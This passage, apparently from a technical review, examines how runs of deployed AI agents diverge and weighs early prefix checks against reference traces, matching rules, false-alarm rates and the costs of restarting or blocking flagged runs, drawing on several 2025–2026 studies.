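
The agents in the studies so far worked on benchmark tasks, often with simulated tools. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) of Adobe examined a deployed assistant that answers questions about product documentation. They ran each of 739 questions ten times and looked for the first step at which the assistant acted differently in two runs of the same question.

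The assistant searches documents and writes its answer from what it finds, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. A run normally starts by loading a configuration, which determines the assistant's tools and document collections. The model may then write some reasoning before it starts a retrieval round, which is one or more searches sent at the same time. After reading the results, the model either starts another round or answers.

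The assistant is deployed, but the 7,390 runs came from an experiment rather than live traffic. The model, tools, documents and sampling settings stayed the same, so the results don't include variation caused by updated documents or a new version of the model.

### From different answers to a first difference

Ten runs of each question give 45 pairs, or 33,255 pairs in total. A language model judged whether the two answers in each pair meant the same thing. Gupta and colleagues excluded the pairs with equivalent answers, which left 8,092, or 24%.

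They then lined up the two traces in each remaining pair, including the model's reasoning and its tool calls, and assigned the pair to the first step that differed. Any difference in the configuration or the number of searches counted. They compared the text of searches and reasoning using the cosine similarity of word counts. If neither query repeats a word, this is the number of shared words divided by $\sqrt{mn}$, where $m$ and $n$ are the queries' lengths in words. For example, the invented queries "delete policy labels" and "remove policy labels" score 2/3, while "audit logs" and "activity history" score 0 despite their similar meaning.

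When both runs send the same number of searches in a round, the procedure matches the two most similar queries, removes them, and repeats. If the least similar match scores below 0.40, the procedure records a difference in content. The threshold for reasoning is 0.45.

| First difference | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Routing (tools or document collections) | 476 | 5.9% |
| Reasoning before the first search | 886 | 10.9% |
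| Round 1: number of searches | 1,623 | 20.1% |
| Round 1: content of searches | 439 | 5.4% |
| Reasoning after round 1 | 366 | 4.5% |
| Round 2: number, tool or content of searches | 670 | 8.3% |
| Reasoning after round 2 | 122 | 1.5% |
| Extra retrieval steps in one run | 990 | 12.2% |
| Small differences in search wording over the whole run | 823 | 10.2% |
| Later steps and other cases | 243 | 3.0% |
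| Generation (only the final text differs) | 1,454 | 18.0% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that search planning is the main cause of inconsistency. They group the searches in both rounds and the small wording differences as retrieval, which accounts for 43.9%, while the three kinds of reasoning difference account for 17.0%. But the 43.9% includes the 823 pairs with small wording differences, in which no single step clearly differed. Without those pairs, retrieval accounts for 33.8%.

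The largest single category of divergence is the number of searches in the first round. For example, on a question about admin and usage reporting in one product, one run sent four searches, including some about audit logs and analytics, and another sent three narrower ones. This category is large partly because the rules require the number of searches to match exactly, while allowing a lot of variation in their content. A run that sends three searches counts as different from one that sends the same three plus a fourth.

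### What a prefix check would detect

Differences in routing and in the number of round 1 searches account for 26% of the pairs with different answers. Both differences occur at the start of a run, but a check that compares only tool names could miss most of these pairs. Two runs can load different configurations with the same tool. And if the trace lists every search as a separate call, a run with three searches and a run with four have the same first two tool names, because both load a configuration and then search.

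To catch the full 26%, the matching rule would have to compare the loaded configurations and count the searches in the round. Also comparing the content of the first searches, at the same 0.40 threshold, would raise coverage to 31%.

True coverage could be higher, because the study records only the first difference in each pair. The 886 pairs that differed first in their early reasoning may also have sent different searches right afterwards. If they all did, coverage would reach 42%. Some of the 990 pairs with extra steps would raise it further. In one such pair, one run loaded its configuration and answered immediately, while the other searched first.

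All of these are shares of pairs with different answers, so they are not comparable with Yagubyan's 60% of first divergences.

The counts also don't show whether pairs are more likely to split in the first round than in the second. Of the 7,616 pairs with the same routing, 39% first differed in the reasoning or searches of round 1. Of the 4,668 pairs that still matched after that, 22% first differed in the reasoning or searches from there to the end of round 2. But if all the pairs with extra steps also split in that stretch, the figure would be 43%.

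The first round is still worth watching because it often determines whether the assistant finds the right page. Each question came with one documentation page known to answer it. When the assistant found that page, it did so in the first retrieval step 68% of the time and in the second 24%. In about 90% of these runs it then kept searching, so many later differences probably arise when it already has what it needs. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often a difference in the first round meant that only one of the two runs found the page.

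### Differences that leave no mark in the trace

In the 1,454 generation pairs, the rules found no difference until the final text, so comparing more calls would not help a monitor. GPT-4o sorted them into 840 pairs in which one answer was more complete, 429 ambiguous pairs, and 185 in which the answers contradicted each other on facts, so at least one must be wrong. For example, when asked what a development sandbox is, one run's answer was that production sandboxes cannot be reset, and another's was that they can be, with caution.

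The 185 contradictions are 2.3% of the pairs with different answers and about 0.6% of all pairs. The researchers didn't count contradictions in the other categories, so it is unclear whether contradictions are more common when the traces differ.

A generation pair doesn't necessarily have identical traces, either. The category includes pairs whose search queries were at least 0.85 similar over the whole run, and pairs in which neither run searched. Slightly different queries can return different documents, so some of the differences attributed to generation may have started in retrieval. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) separates the two sources by measuring how much answers vary when the model receives the same documents each time. The same measurement on the Adobe assistant would show how much of the 18% comes from the writing alone.

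Many failures also repeat from run to run, as in the earlier studies, and comparing runs cannot reveal them. The assistant found the right page in 61.5% of runs. It found the page in all ten runs for 50.9% of questions and in at least one run for 69.4%. The remaining 30.6% of questions, for which it never found the page, account for about four fifths of the runs that missed it. Missing the page is only a rough measure of failure, though, because a correct answer can come from another page, and a run can find the right page and still answer incorrectly.

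### The missing false alarms

Gupta and colleagues looked for trace differences only in the pairs with different answers. The other 25,163 pairs, about three quarters of the total, had equivalent answers, but their traces may have differed too. Any such differences would be false alarms for a monitor meant to catch changed answers.

A check of routing and the number of searches in round 1 would flag 2,099 of the pairs with different answers. If it also flagged 8.3% of the equivalent pairs, half of its alarms would be false. If it flagged 26% of them, the same rate as for pairs with different answers, 76% of its alarms would be false, no better than flagging pairs at random. The real rate is unknown, but the researchers could find it by applying the same rules to the equivalent pairs, whose traces they already have.

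Without that comparison, we also can't easily tell whether the first difference was related to the different answers. In one run of one pair, the assistant noted that the user was asking about "dispatcher fields" and that it would search the documentation, while in the other it wrote no reasoning. The rules assign this pair to reasoning, although the note only restates the question. A better test would fix the number of first-round searches for each question and check whether the answers become more consistent. Gupta and colleagues suggest such constraints but haven't tested them.

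The percentages are also uncertain. The researchers tried only one set of similarity thresholds, and they acknowledge that the size of each category may depend on that choice. A single question can contribute up to 45 pairs, so a few erratic questions could have a large effect on the distribution. The study covers only one assistant, which tends to send several searches at once, so its runs can differ in the number of searches. Mehta's question-answering agents took one action at a time, so their runs could not differ in this way.

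### Other operators' experience

Operators have published very little about how well comparing runs with a reference trace works in production, though they do monitor their agents. According to *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of the teams in its case studies evaluated their agents without a benchmark set and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests.

*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) comes closest to giving a useful figure. In a four-month pilot, three engineering teams used the paper's software to evaluate agents during development. The software can detect missing steps or unexpected branches by comparing the steps an agent took with the structure the team expected. Traces that deviated from that structure failed 2.1 times as often as those that conformed.

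This gives some support for using a reference, but not for a two-call check, because the comparison covers whole traces. Guo and colleagues don't report how many traces deviated. If one in five did, deviating traces would account for only about a third of all failures. Harder requests may cause both deviations and failures, a problem that also affects Yagubyan's comparison between conditions. Guo and colleagues caution that the link is observational and that an agent may have good reason to deviate when a tool returns something unexpected.

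The pilot also provides a rare count of alerts, although these were triggered by drops in quality scores between versions of an agent, not by comparing individual runs with a reference. The teams judged 8 of the 23 alerts genuine, 12 borderline and 3 false. Only 35% were clearly right, compared with 88% when Guo and colleagues simulated updates to the model. A monitor that does well in a simulation may therefore raise many more doubtful alerts in practice.

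*Validating agentic behavior when "correct" isn't deterministic* (Mittal and Sharma, Microsoft, 2026) describes how strict matching causes false alarms for an agent that operates software through its graphical interface. In one example, a slow network keeps a loading screen open for a few extra seconds. The agent waits and completes the task, but the test fails because the run doesn't match the recorded one. The paper's alternative requires only the screens that appeared in every successful reference run. In a controlled test, this method distinguished successful runs from failed ones with 100% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for the agent's own assessment. But it judged whole runs in a test suite, so the result provides little evidence about early warnings on live traffic.

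Other operators compare scores or look for specific faults instead of matching traces. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coding-tool company Explyt tests its agent every night on a small benchmark, with language models reviewing the complete runs. Wink, a monitor for coding agents, checks runs at fixed intervals for problems such as failed tool calls or drift from the user's specification, according to *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026).

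Comparing production runs with a reference is still mostly a proposal. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends comparing every production run with a library of known scenarios and flagging any that resemble none of them. *AgentAssay* (2026) suggests raising an alarm when incoming traces as a whole shift away from a baseline, which could reveal a change in the agent but would not identify which runs fail.

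Testing any of these monitors requires knowing which production runs failed, and operators often don't know this. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives the example of NEXUS, a system that recorded agents' activity for about ten weeks. Its pilot on real traces included only 15 production tasks, with no labels to show whether the changes it detected were real.

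## Building the monitor: reference, matching rule, number of calls and response

Anyone who builds a prefix check has to decide what to compare a run with, which calls count as the same, how many calls to wait for and what to do with a flagged run. Yagubyan sets the number of calls at two and suggests human review or a retry, but specifies little about the reference or the matching rule. The reference and matching rule determine how many false alarms the check raises, and the response determines how much work each one wastes.

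### Choosing the reference

Suppose an agent has three good ways to open a task and uses them in 70%, 20% and 10% of its runs. If the reference is a single earlier run, a new run opens differently $1 - (0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2) = 46\%$ of the time. If the reference is the most common opening, the mismatch rate falls to 30%. A monitor that accepts either of the two most common openings flags 10% of runs. These mismatches are all false alarms, because all three openings work.

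Accepting more openings means the check catches fewer failures, because failing runs use those openings too. Rare openings are also hard to find. Yagubyan ran each task ten times, which leaves a 35% chance of missing an opening the agent uses one time in ten. Getting that chance below 5% takes 29 runs.

The operator could also build the reference from successful runs only, so that a common mistake doesn't become the reference. The method then needs correctness labels, because someone has to judge the trial runs, but judging thirty trial runs once is much less work than judging every production run. The operator can't build this reference if the agent never completes the task.

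References written by hand or generated by a program can also be wrong. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) audited a benchmark with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In 360 of 945 tasks (38%), the stored call sequence contradicted the request. One cause was that the task generator drew some values twice, once for the request and once for the reference. Most of the contradictions were in arguments, but in 58 tasks the reference named the wrong tools, so even a check that compares only tool names would flag correct runs. Agents' measured accuracy was 46.8% against corrected sequences but 27.5% against the stored ones.

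### Deciding which calls match

Developers can already choose from several matching rules in software for testing agents. AgentEvals, a library from LangChain, has four modes for comparing a run with a reference. Strict mode requires the same tool calls in the same order, and unordered mode allows any order. Superset mode lets the agent make extra calls, while subset mode forbids any call that isn't in the reference. LangChain suggests strict mode when order matters, such as when the agent must look up a policy before authorising an action. By default, two calls match only if the tool and arguments are the same, though developers can relax this for individual tools.

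With run A of the meeting task as the reference, run B fails in every mode by default because its search query and event title differ from A's. If the monitor compares only tool names, B passes in every mode. Run C, which skipped the contact lookup, passes only in subset mode.

These modes are meant for finished runs, and not all of them work on a prefix. Superset mode would require a contact lookup, but an agent that hasn't made one after two calls may still make one on the third. Subset mode forbids calls to tools outside the reference, so a single such call breaks the rule at any point in the run. A monitor could therefore check each new call against all the tools in the reference, whatever their order. Apple's *ToolCallEvaluator* supports this kind of rule with a list of tools that the agent must not call.

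Comparing only tool names misses some serious errors. In another experiment, Gurram changed one argument in an agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London, and compared the result with an ordinary run of the same task. Over 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the agent's calls all ran without validation errors, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for an agent to notice the mistake and repeat the call correctly.

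A monitor that compares only tool names would pass the altered call every time. Gurram's result shows how much damage a wrong argument in the first call can do. It doesn't contradict Yagubyan's finding that agents' ordinary variation in arguments was mostly harmless, because Gurram chose changes that altered the meaning of the call.

Comparing raw arguments would raise too many false alarms, so a monitor should first remove differences that don't matter. Gurram's checker ignores capitalization, extra spaces, accents and the order of attendees, and converts dates and times to a single format. It therefore matches "3 pm" with "15:00", but it would still count "Meeting with Dave" and "Acme Corp meeting" as a mismatch, even though both are acceptable titles.

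Free-text arguments need separate matching rules for each tool. Potato, an annotation tool, lets developers compare arguments in general but ignore them for searches. Pydantic's evaluation library can check a single argument, for example that the first refund call has the right order number. For the meeting task, a sensible rule would ignore the search query and the title and check the date, time and attendee. Of these arguments, only the query appears in the first two calls of a normal run, so the most useful comparison comes at the third call.

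Parallel calls also complicate matching, because many agents can request several calls in one response and their order usually doesn't matter. If one run requests a mail search and then a calendar listing in the same response, and another requests them in reverse, a position-by-position check finds two mismatches. Treating the calls as a set avoids this. But a set doesn't record repeats, so it would miss the difference between three searches and four, which was the most common first difference in the Adobe assistant. The operator also has to decide whether "two calls" means two individual calls or two rounds of calls.

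An extra call near the start of a trace can misalign every later call with the reference. *shadow-diff*, a software library that finds the first divergence between two traces, therefore aligns them and allows gaps. It scores each pair of responses on differences in tools (weight 0.40), text (0.25), argument values (0.20) and the reason the model stopped (0.15), and ignores totals below 0.12. With these weights, completely different argument values count as a divergence on their own, as does text that differs by about half.

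According to the library's comments, a difference in the tool sequence is almost always a real regression. That may be reasonable when a developer compares two versions of an agent, but Lee's results on unusual first tools don't support it for repeated runs of one version.

Alignment also helps less after two calls, because if the second call is unexpected, only later calls can show whether the agent added a step or took another route. Pydantic's library can give partial credit by scoring a trace on the longest sequence of tools it shares with the reference. An agent that calls a, x, b instead of a, b, c scores 2/3, but with two calls on each side, the only possible scores are 0, 1/2 and 1.

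### How many calls to check

A longer prefix catches more divergences but raises more false alarms. If a successful run has a 5% chance of departing harmlessly from the reference at each step, the monitor flags 10% of successful runs after two calls, 23% after five and 40% after ten. For some agents, no prefix length works well. In Mehta's coding experiment, Claude's runs rarely diverged at the first step but had nearly always diverged by the fifth.

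Repeated checks also flag more successful runs by mistake. Ten independent checks that each flag 5% of successful runs would together flag 40% of them. To keep the total at 5%, each check could flag only about 0.5%. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets its threshold using the highest score that each successful run reached at any check, because a single crossing stops the run. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) limits the total share of successful runs that may be lost and divides that allowance among the early rounds. With a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, this method saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much compute as the best single check.

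A monitor can also wait until it has enough evidence. The predictor in *Divergent Paths* (2026) estimates a run's chance of success during the run, and stops it only when the estimate is above 90% or below 10%. On one benchmark, it stopped 45% of runs early, predicted their outcomes correctly 84% of the time, and saved 20% of all steps. On another, the corresponding figures were 37%, 90% and 16%. Some of the stopped runs were predicted successes, so an operator who wants to stop only failing runs would save fewer steps. The predictor was also somewhat overconfident on the first benchmark, since predictions made with over 90% confidence should be right over 90% of the time.

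### From repeated inputs to new ones

For each task, Yagubyan repeated the same request, but production requests usually differ. The proposed monitor compares a new request with a reference for its "task type", and Yagubyan didn't test that comparison.

The benchmark's task list shows why it could be difficult. Suppose each of Yagubyan's five categories is a task type, and its reference is the most common pair of opening tools in the list of expected calls. If a run that ends after one call counts as a mismatch, an agent that followed the expected sequence exactly would match its reference on only 9 of the 19 tasks, and the monitor would flag the other 10. The three computation tasks all open with a product search and a calculation, but the four multi-tool tasks have four different openings.

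Narrower request types, such as "schedule a meeting with someone who emailed us", would help. But each type needs its own trial runs, and something has to sort incoming requests into types. A sorting mistake would look like a deviation by the agent.

Agents also differ in how consistently they behave across tasks. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, studied 9,191 runs of six coding agents. They trained a model to predict success from 12 features, such as the number of steps and the share of steps spent on file searches. For each run, they recorded how much each feature contributed to the prediction, then compared runs by the cosine similarity of these contributions.

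| Agent | Similarity on the same task | Similarity across all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Llama 405B | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Llama 70B | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Llama 8B | 0.32 | 0.09 |

The sixth agent, GPT-4o, had too few repeated tasks for a reliable comparison. The Llama agents' runs were somewhat similar when they repeated a task, but had almost nothing in common across different tasks. A reference recorded on one bug fix would probably be a poor guide to how they should approach another, but one for Claude might still be useful on other tasks.

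These scores summarise whole runs, not opening calls, and they depend heavily on the method. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, similarity across tasks was between 0.28 and 0.54 for all six agents, and the gap between Claude and Llama disappeared. Banerjee and Raichura describe early prediction from such signals as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

Opening calls may transfer between tasks better than whole runs, since coding agents tend to start by looking around the code whatever the bug. But an opening that an agent uses on every task, in good and bad runs alike, can't help identify the bad ones, so the openings that transfer most easily are likely to be the least informative.

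The monitor could instead compare the first call with the user's request. If the user asks about London, the weather lookup should be for London. Gurram suggests this check, which needs no reference trace and works on new inputs. In a replay it separated altered runs from ordinary ones, though Gurram notes that this was partly due to how the runs were altered. The check can't cover values that the agent has to look up first, such as Dave's address.

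### When the reference goes out of date

A reference describes one combination of model, prompt and tools, and even a small change can alter the usual calls. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote its tool calls as plain text, as Gurram's agents did, it called a tool in 61% of runs, compared with 93.5% when it used its built-in format. A reference from one setup would be a poor guide to the other, even though the model is the same.

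The monitor can also flag an improvement as a fault. If a developer adds a tool that finds an email and its sender's contact details in one call, the agent may start using it on every meeting request, and the monitor will flag every run. The operator can at least see from the sudden jump in flags that something has changed. It is worse if the office introduces a new rule, such as checking the calendar before every booking, and the agent keeps following its old routine. Every run then breaks the rule, but the monitor flags none of them because they still match the old reference.

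The operator therefore needs to record new traces after every change to the model, prompt, tools or sampling settings. With 20 task types and 30 trial runs each, every update takes 600 runs. Updating the reference automatically from recent traffic would avoid these runs, but if the agent's behavior gradually got worse, the worse behavior would become part of the reference.

### What to do with a flagged run

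The value of a restart depends on how often restarted runs succeed. Suppose 1,000 runs succeed at Yagubyan's average rate of 77.1%, so 229 of them fail. Suppose also that the check flags 40% of failing runs and 15% of successful ones. Both flagging rates are assumed. The monitor then flags about 208 runs, of which 92 (44%) would fail and 116 would succeed without a restart. If the operator restarts all 208 and they succeed at the average rate, about 160 succeed instead of 116, a gain of 44.

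In general, if the monitor flags $F$ runs, a fraction $s$ of them would have succeeded if left alone, and restarted runs succeed at rate $r$, then

$$\text{gain} = F(r - s).$$

Restarting flagged runs gains nothing on average if the flags carry no information, because flagged and restarted runs both succeed 77% of the time. There is also no gain if the flags only identify hard tasks. Suppose 400 runs are on hard tasks, where 44% fail, and 600 are on easy tasks, where 9% fail. If the agent's first calls are unusual in 52% of the hard runs, whether or not the run is about to fail, and never in the easy ones, the monitor still flags 208 runs and catches 92 failures. But each restarted run faces the same hard task and succeeds 56% of the time, as often as the flagged runs would have without a restart.

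| What the flags pick out | Flagged runs | Failures among them | Success after restart | Successes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 208 | 92 | 77% | 44 |
| Nothing | 208 | 48 | 77% | 0 |
| Hard tasks | 208 | 92 | 56% | 0 |

The operator has to actually restart runs to distinguish the first row from the third, because counting flags and failures isn't enough. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested restarts in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, using a small trained model that predicts failure from the visible part of an unfinished coding run. They set it to flag 25% of successful runs. Restarting the flagged runs from scratch raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 66.8%, or one extra task out of 500. The restarted runs must therefore have succeeded about as often as the flagged ones would have. A second method, based on the idea that a failing run may contain useful edits, raised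 the share to 71.8%.

The assumed rates are also generous for a two-call check. They give a single yes-or-no flag an AUROC of $(1 + 0.40 - 0.15)/2 = 0.625$, and Mehta's scores at the second step were all lower.

Human review doesn't depend on a restart succeeding. At the assumed rates, a reviewer would find 92 failures in the 208 flagged runs, compared with about 48 in 208 runs chosen at random, though 137 failures would go unflagged. But after two calls, the reviewer might see only a mail search and a calendar listing, with no way to know how the run will end. Unless the next call does something irreversible, it makes more sense to wait for the result, and a comparison of the whole trace would be ready by then.

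Sampling two extra runs for every flagged request would add 416 runs, or 42% of the original total. The benefit may be small, since majority votes barely improved accuracy in Mehta's question-answering study.

Blocking makes sense for calls that are hard to undo. If the operator permanently blocked all 208 flagged runs, the monitor would prevent 92 failures but lose 116 successes. That is worthwhile only if a failure does at least 1.26 times as much harm as a success does good. This may be true of payments but probably isn't true of meeting requests.

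### Restarting after two calls or fifteen

The case for an early check is strongest when runs are long. Suppose each run in the worked example takes 20 calls. Restarting a flagged run discards two calls if the check comes after the second call, and fifteen if it comes after the fifteenth. The last row assumes that after fifteen calls the monitor can catch 60% of failing runs and flag only 10% of successful ones.

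| When the monitor restarts runs | Calls thrown away | Successes gained | Calls thrown away per success gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 calls | 416 | 44 | 9 |
| After 15 calls, same accuracy | 3,120 | 44 | 71 |
| After 15 calls, better accuracy | 3,210 | 88 | 36 |

The more accurate late check gains twice as many successes, but each added success takes about four times as many calls. Counting calls understates the difference, because the model processes a longer conversation at each step. If every call adds the same amount of text, the first two calls account for about 1% of all the text processed in a 20-call run, and the first fifteen for 57%. A late restart is also riskier, because the agent may already have acted. Yagubyan mentions that running an agent again could produce duplicate emails and conflicting calendar events.

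How much a monitor gains by waiting depends on the task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents state their confidence after every step of long web-research and expert-question tasks. Halfway through, neither this confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities had an average AUROC above 0.60. All were still below 0.70 at 90% of the run, but stated confidence reached 0.85 at the end.

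Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. On the hardest web-search benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of approach, with an average of 8.5 per run. Low confidence in a search that the agent is about to abandon is weak evidence about its final answer, and the same is presumably true of an unusual opening query.

On command-line tasks, where early actions change files and limit what the agent can do later, agents' stated confidence halfway through a task had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78. The more accurate late check in the table corresponds to an AUROC of 0.75, so that accuracy is plausible for command-line tasks but not for web research. However, these scores pool different tasks, so the agents' confidence may partly reflect how hard each task is, which wouldn't help with restarts.

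For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish, then restarting it if its final confidence is low. In their tests, this was more accurate than having the agent pause and reconsider during the run, and took a similar number of steps. The methods differ in more than timing, because the restarted agent also learns that its previous answer was probably wrong.

### Monitors that researchers have tried

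Gurram tested a monitor that needs no reference. It withholds the agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. For GPT-4o-mini, it withheld a third of the answers and cut the share of all tasks in which the agent delivered a wrong answer from 56% to 33%, under a crude scoring method. But withholding a third of the answers at random would have cut that share to 37%.

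Under Gurram's stricter scoring, the monitor did worse than chance. It withheld answers on 186 tasks, of which the unmonitored agent got 100 wrong, while a random selection of the same size would be expected to include 130 wrong answers. Some of the difference comes from variation between runs. The monitor also failed to detect the altered arguments described earlier, stopping about 3% of runs with or without them. When Gurram gave the agent a full description of each tool's arguments, malformed calls mostly disappeared and the error rule fired on only 2.7% of runs. A prefix check should also be compared with random flags at the same rate, because any monitor that stops enough runs will stop some failures.

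Trained monitors do better, but only slightly at the start of a run. StopLoss, the monitor built by Liang and colleagues, uses small language models that process the three most recent actions and their results. It checks a run at step 5 and at every third step after that. At the first check, its AUROC was about 0.64 for runs of GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 0.45 to 0.49 for the small models before training. The monitor was trained on thousands of runs and had access to arguments and results, yet at step 5 it was only slightly better than the two-call check assumed in the worked example.

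The threshold also transferred poorly. Liang and colleagues aimed to stop at most 5% of successful runs. On SWE-bench Verified, StopLoss stopped 1% of GPT-5.6 Luna's successful runs and none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, it stopped 28% of Luna's and 8% of Sonnet's. Stopping runs early cut Luna's cost per solved task on Pro by 24%, but it also cut the number of solved tasks from 144 to 104. These figures come from replaying finished runs, and StopLoss didn't restart the ones it stopped.

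Monitoring can also cost more than it saves. Liang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 as a judge of Sonnet's runs. It ranked failures better than StopLoss and caught about a third of them on SWE-bench Verified, but its fees raised the cost per solved task by 35%. A prefix check would avoid this problem.

Comparing tool names misses some of the most useful early signals. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) gave agents unreliable tool results and could predict later failures from the first tool interaction alone, using simple features such as how many words the question shared with the search query and the returned text. Ruan and colleagues predicted failure from the model's hidden states in the first round, which requires access to the model's internals.

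Even if such an early signal mostly reflects how hard the task is, it can help an operator save money by abandoning hopeless tasks.

Runs that start identically can also end differently, as in an example in *PrefixGuard* (2026). Liang and colleagues label every stage of a failed run as one to abort, so the same opening can have opposite labels in two runs. A monitor can learn at most how often runs with that opening fail from such data. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) separates good early steps from those already on a failing path by using the first critical error that the agent didn't correct.

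Steering agents during a run has produced larger gains. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, tested LivePlan, which applies fixed rules to each action before it runs. The rules cover problems such as editing code before locating the bug, repeating an action, or spending more than seven steps in one phase. For serious problems, LivePlan blocks the action and gives the agent advice, up to five times in a row. For milder ones, it allows the action and gives the advice afterwards. Across three models and two benchmarks, LivePlan raised the share of solved tasks by 5 to 15 percentage points.

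LivePlan intervened in 83–94% of runs on SWE-bench Pro, so its success doesn't depend on picking out failing runs. Much of the gain came from the advice, which a stronger model wrote. Replacing that advice with fixed messages reduced the gain on that benchmark from 5–15 points to 2–6. The rules still helped avoid unnecessary interference. Across the three models, 11 tasks that the ordinary agent had solved failed under LivePlan, compared with 44 when the stronger model gave advice every five steps regardless. Some of these changes were random, because two runs of the ordinary agent gave different results on 12–20% of tasks.

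LivePlan compares a run with a general plan for fixing bugs, not with a reference trace, and most of its rules need more than two calls to detect anything. Yagubyan proposed comparing the first two calls with a reference but did not run the check, and nobody appears to have published a live trial of it.

In a simple trial, the monitor would log its flags without acting on them, and people would grade a sample of flagged and unflagged runs. To test restarts, the operator would restart a random half of the flagged runs and let the others continue. At the rates in the worked example, 1,000 runs would yield 104 flagged runs in each half, with success rates of 77% and 56%, a difference of about three standard errors. Detecting a benefit as small as the one Wang and colleagues found for restarting from scratch would take far more runs.
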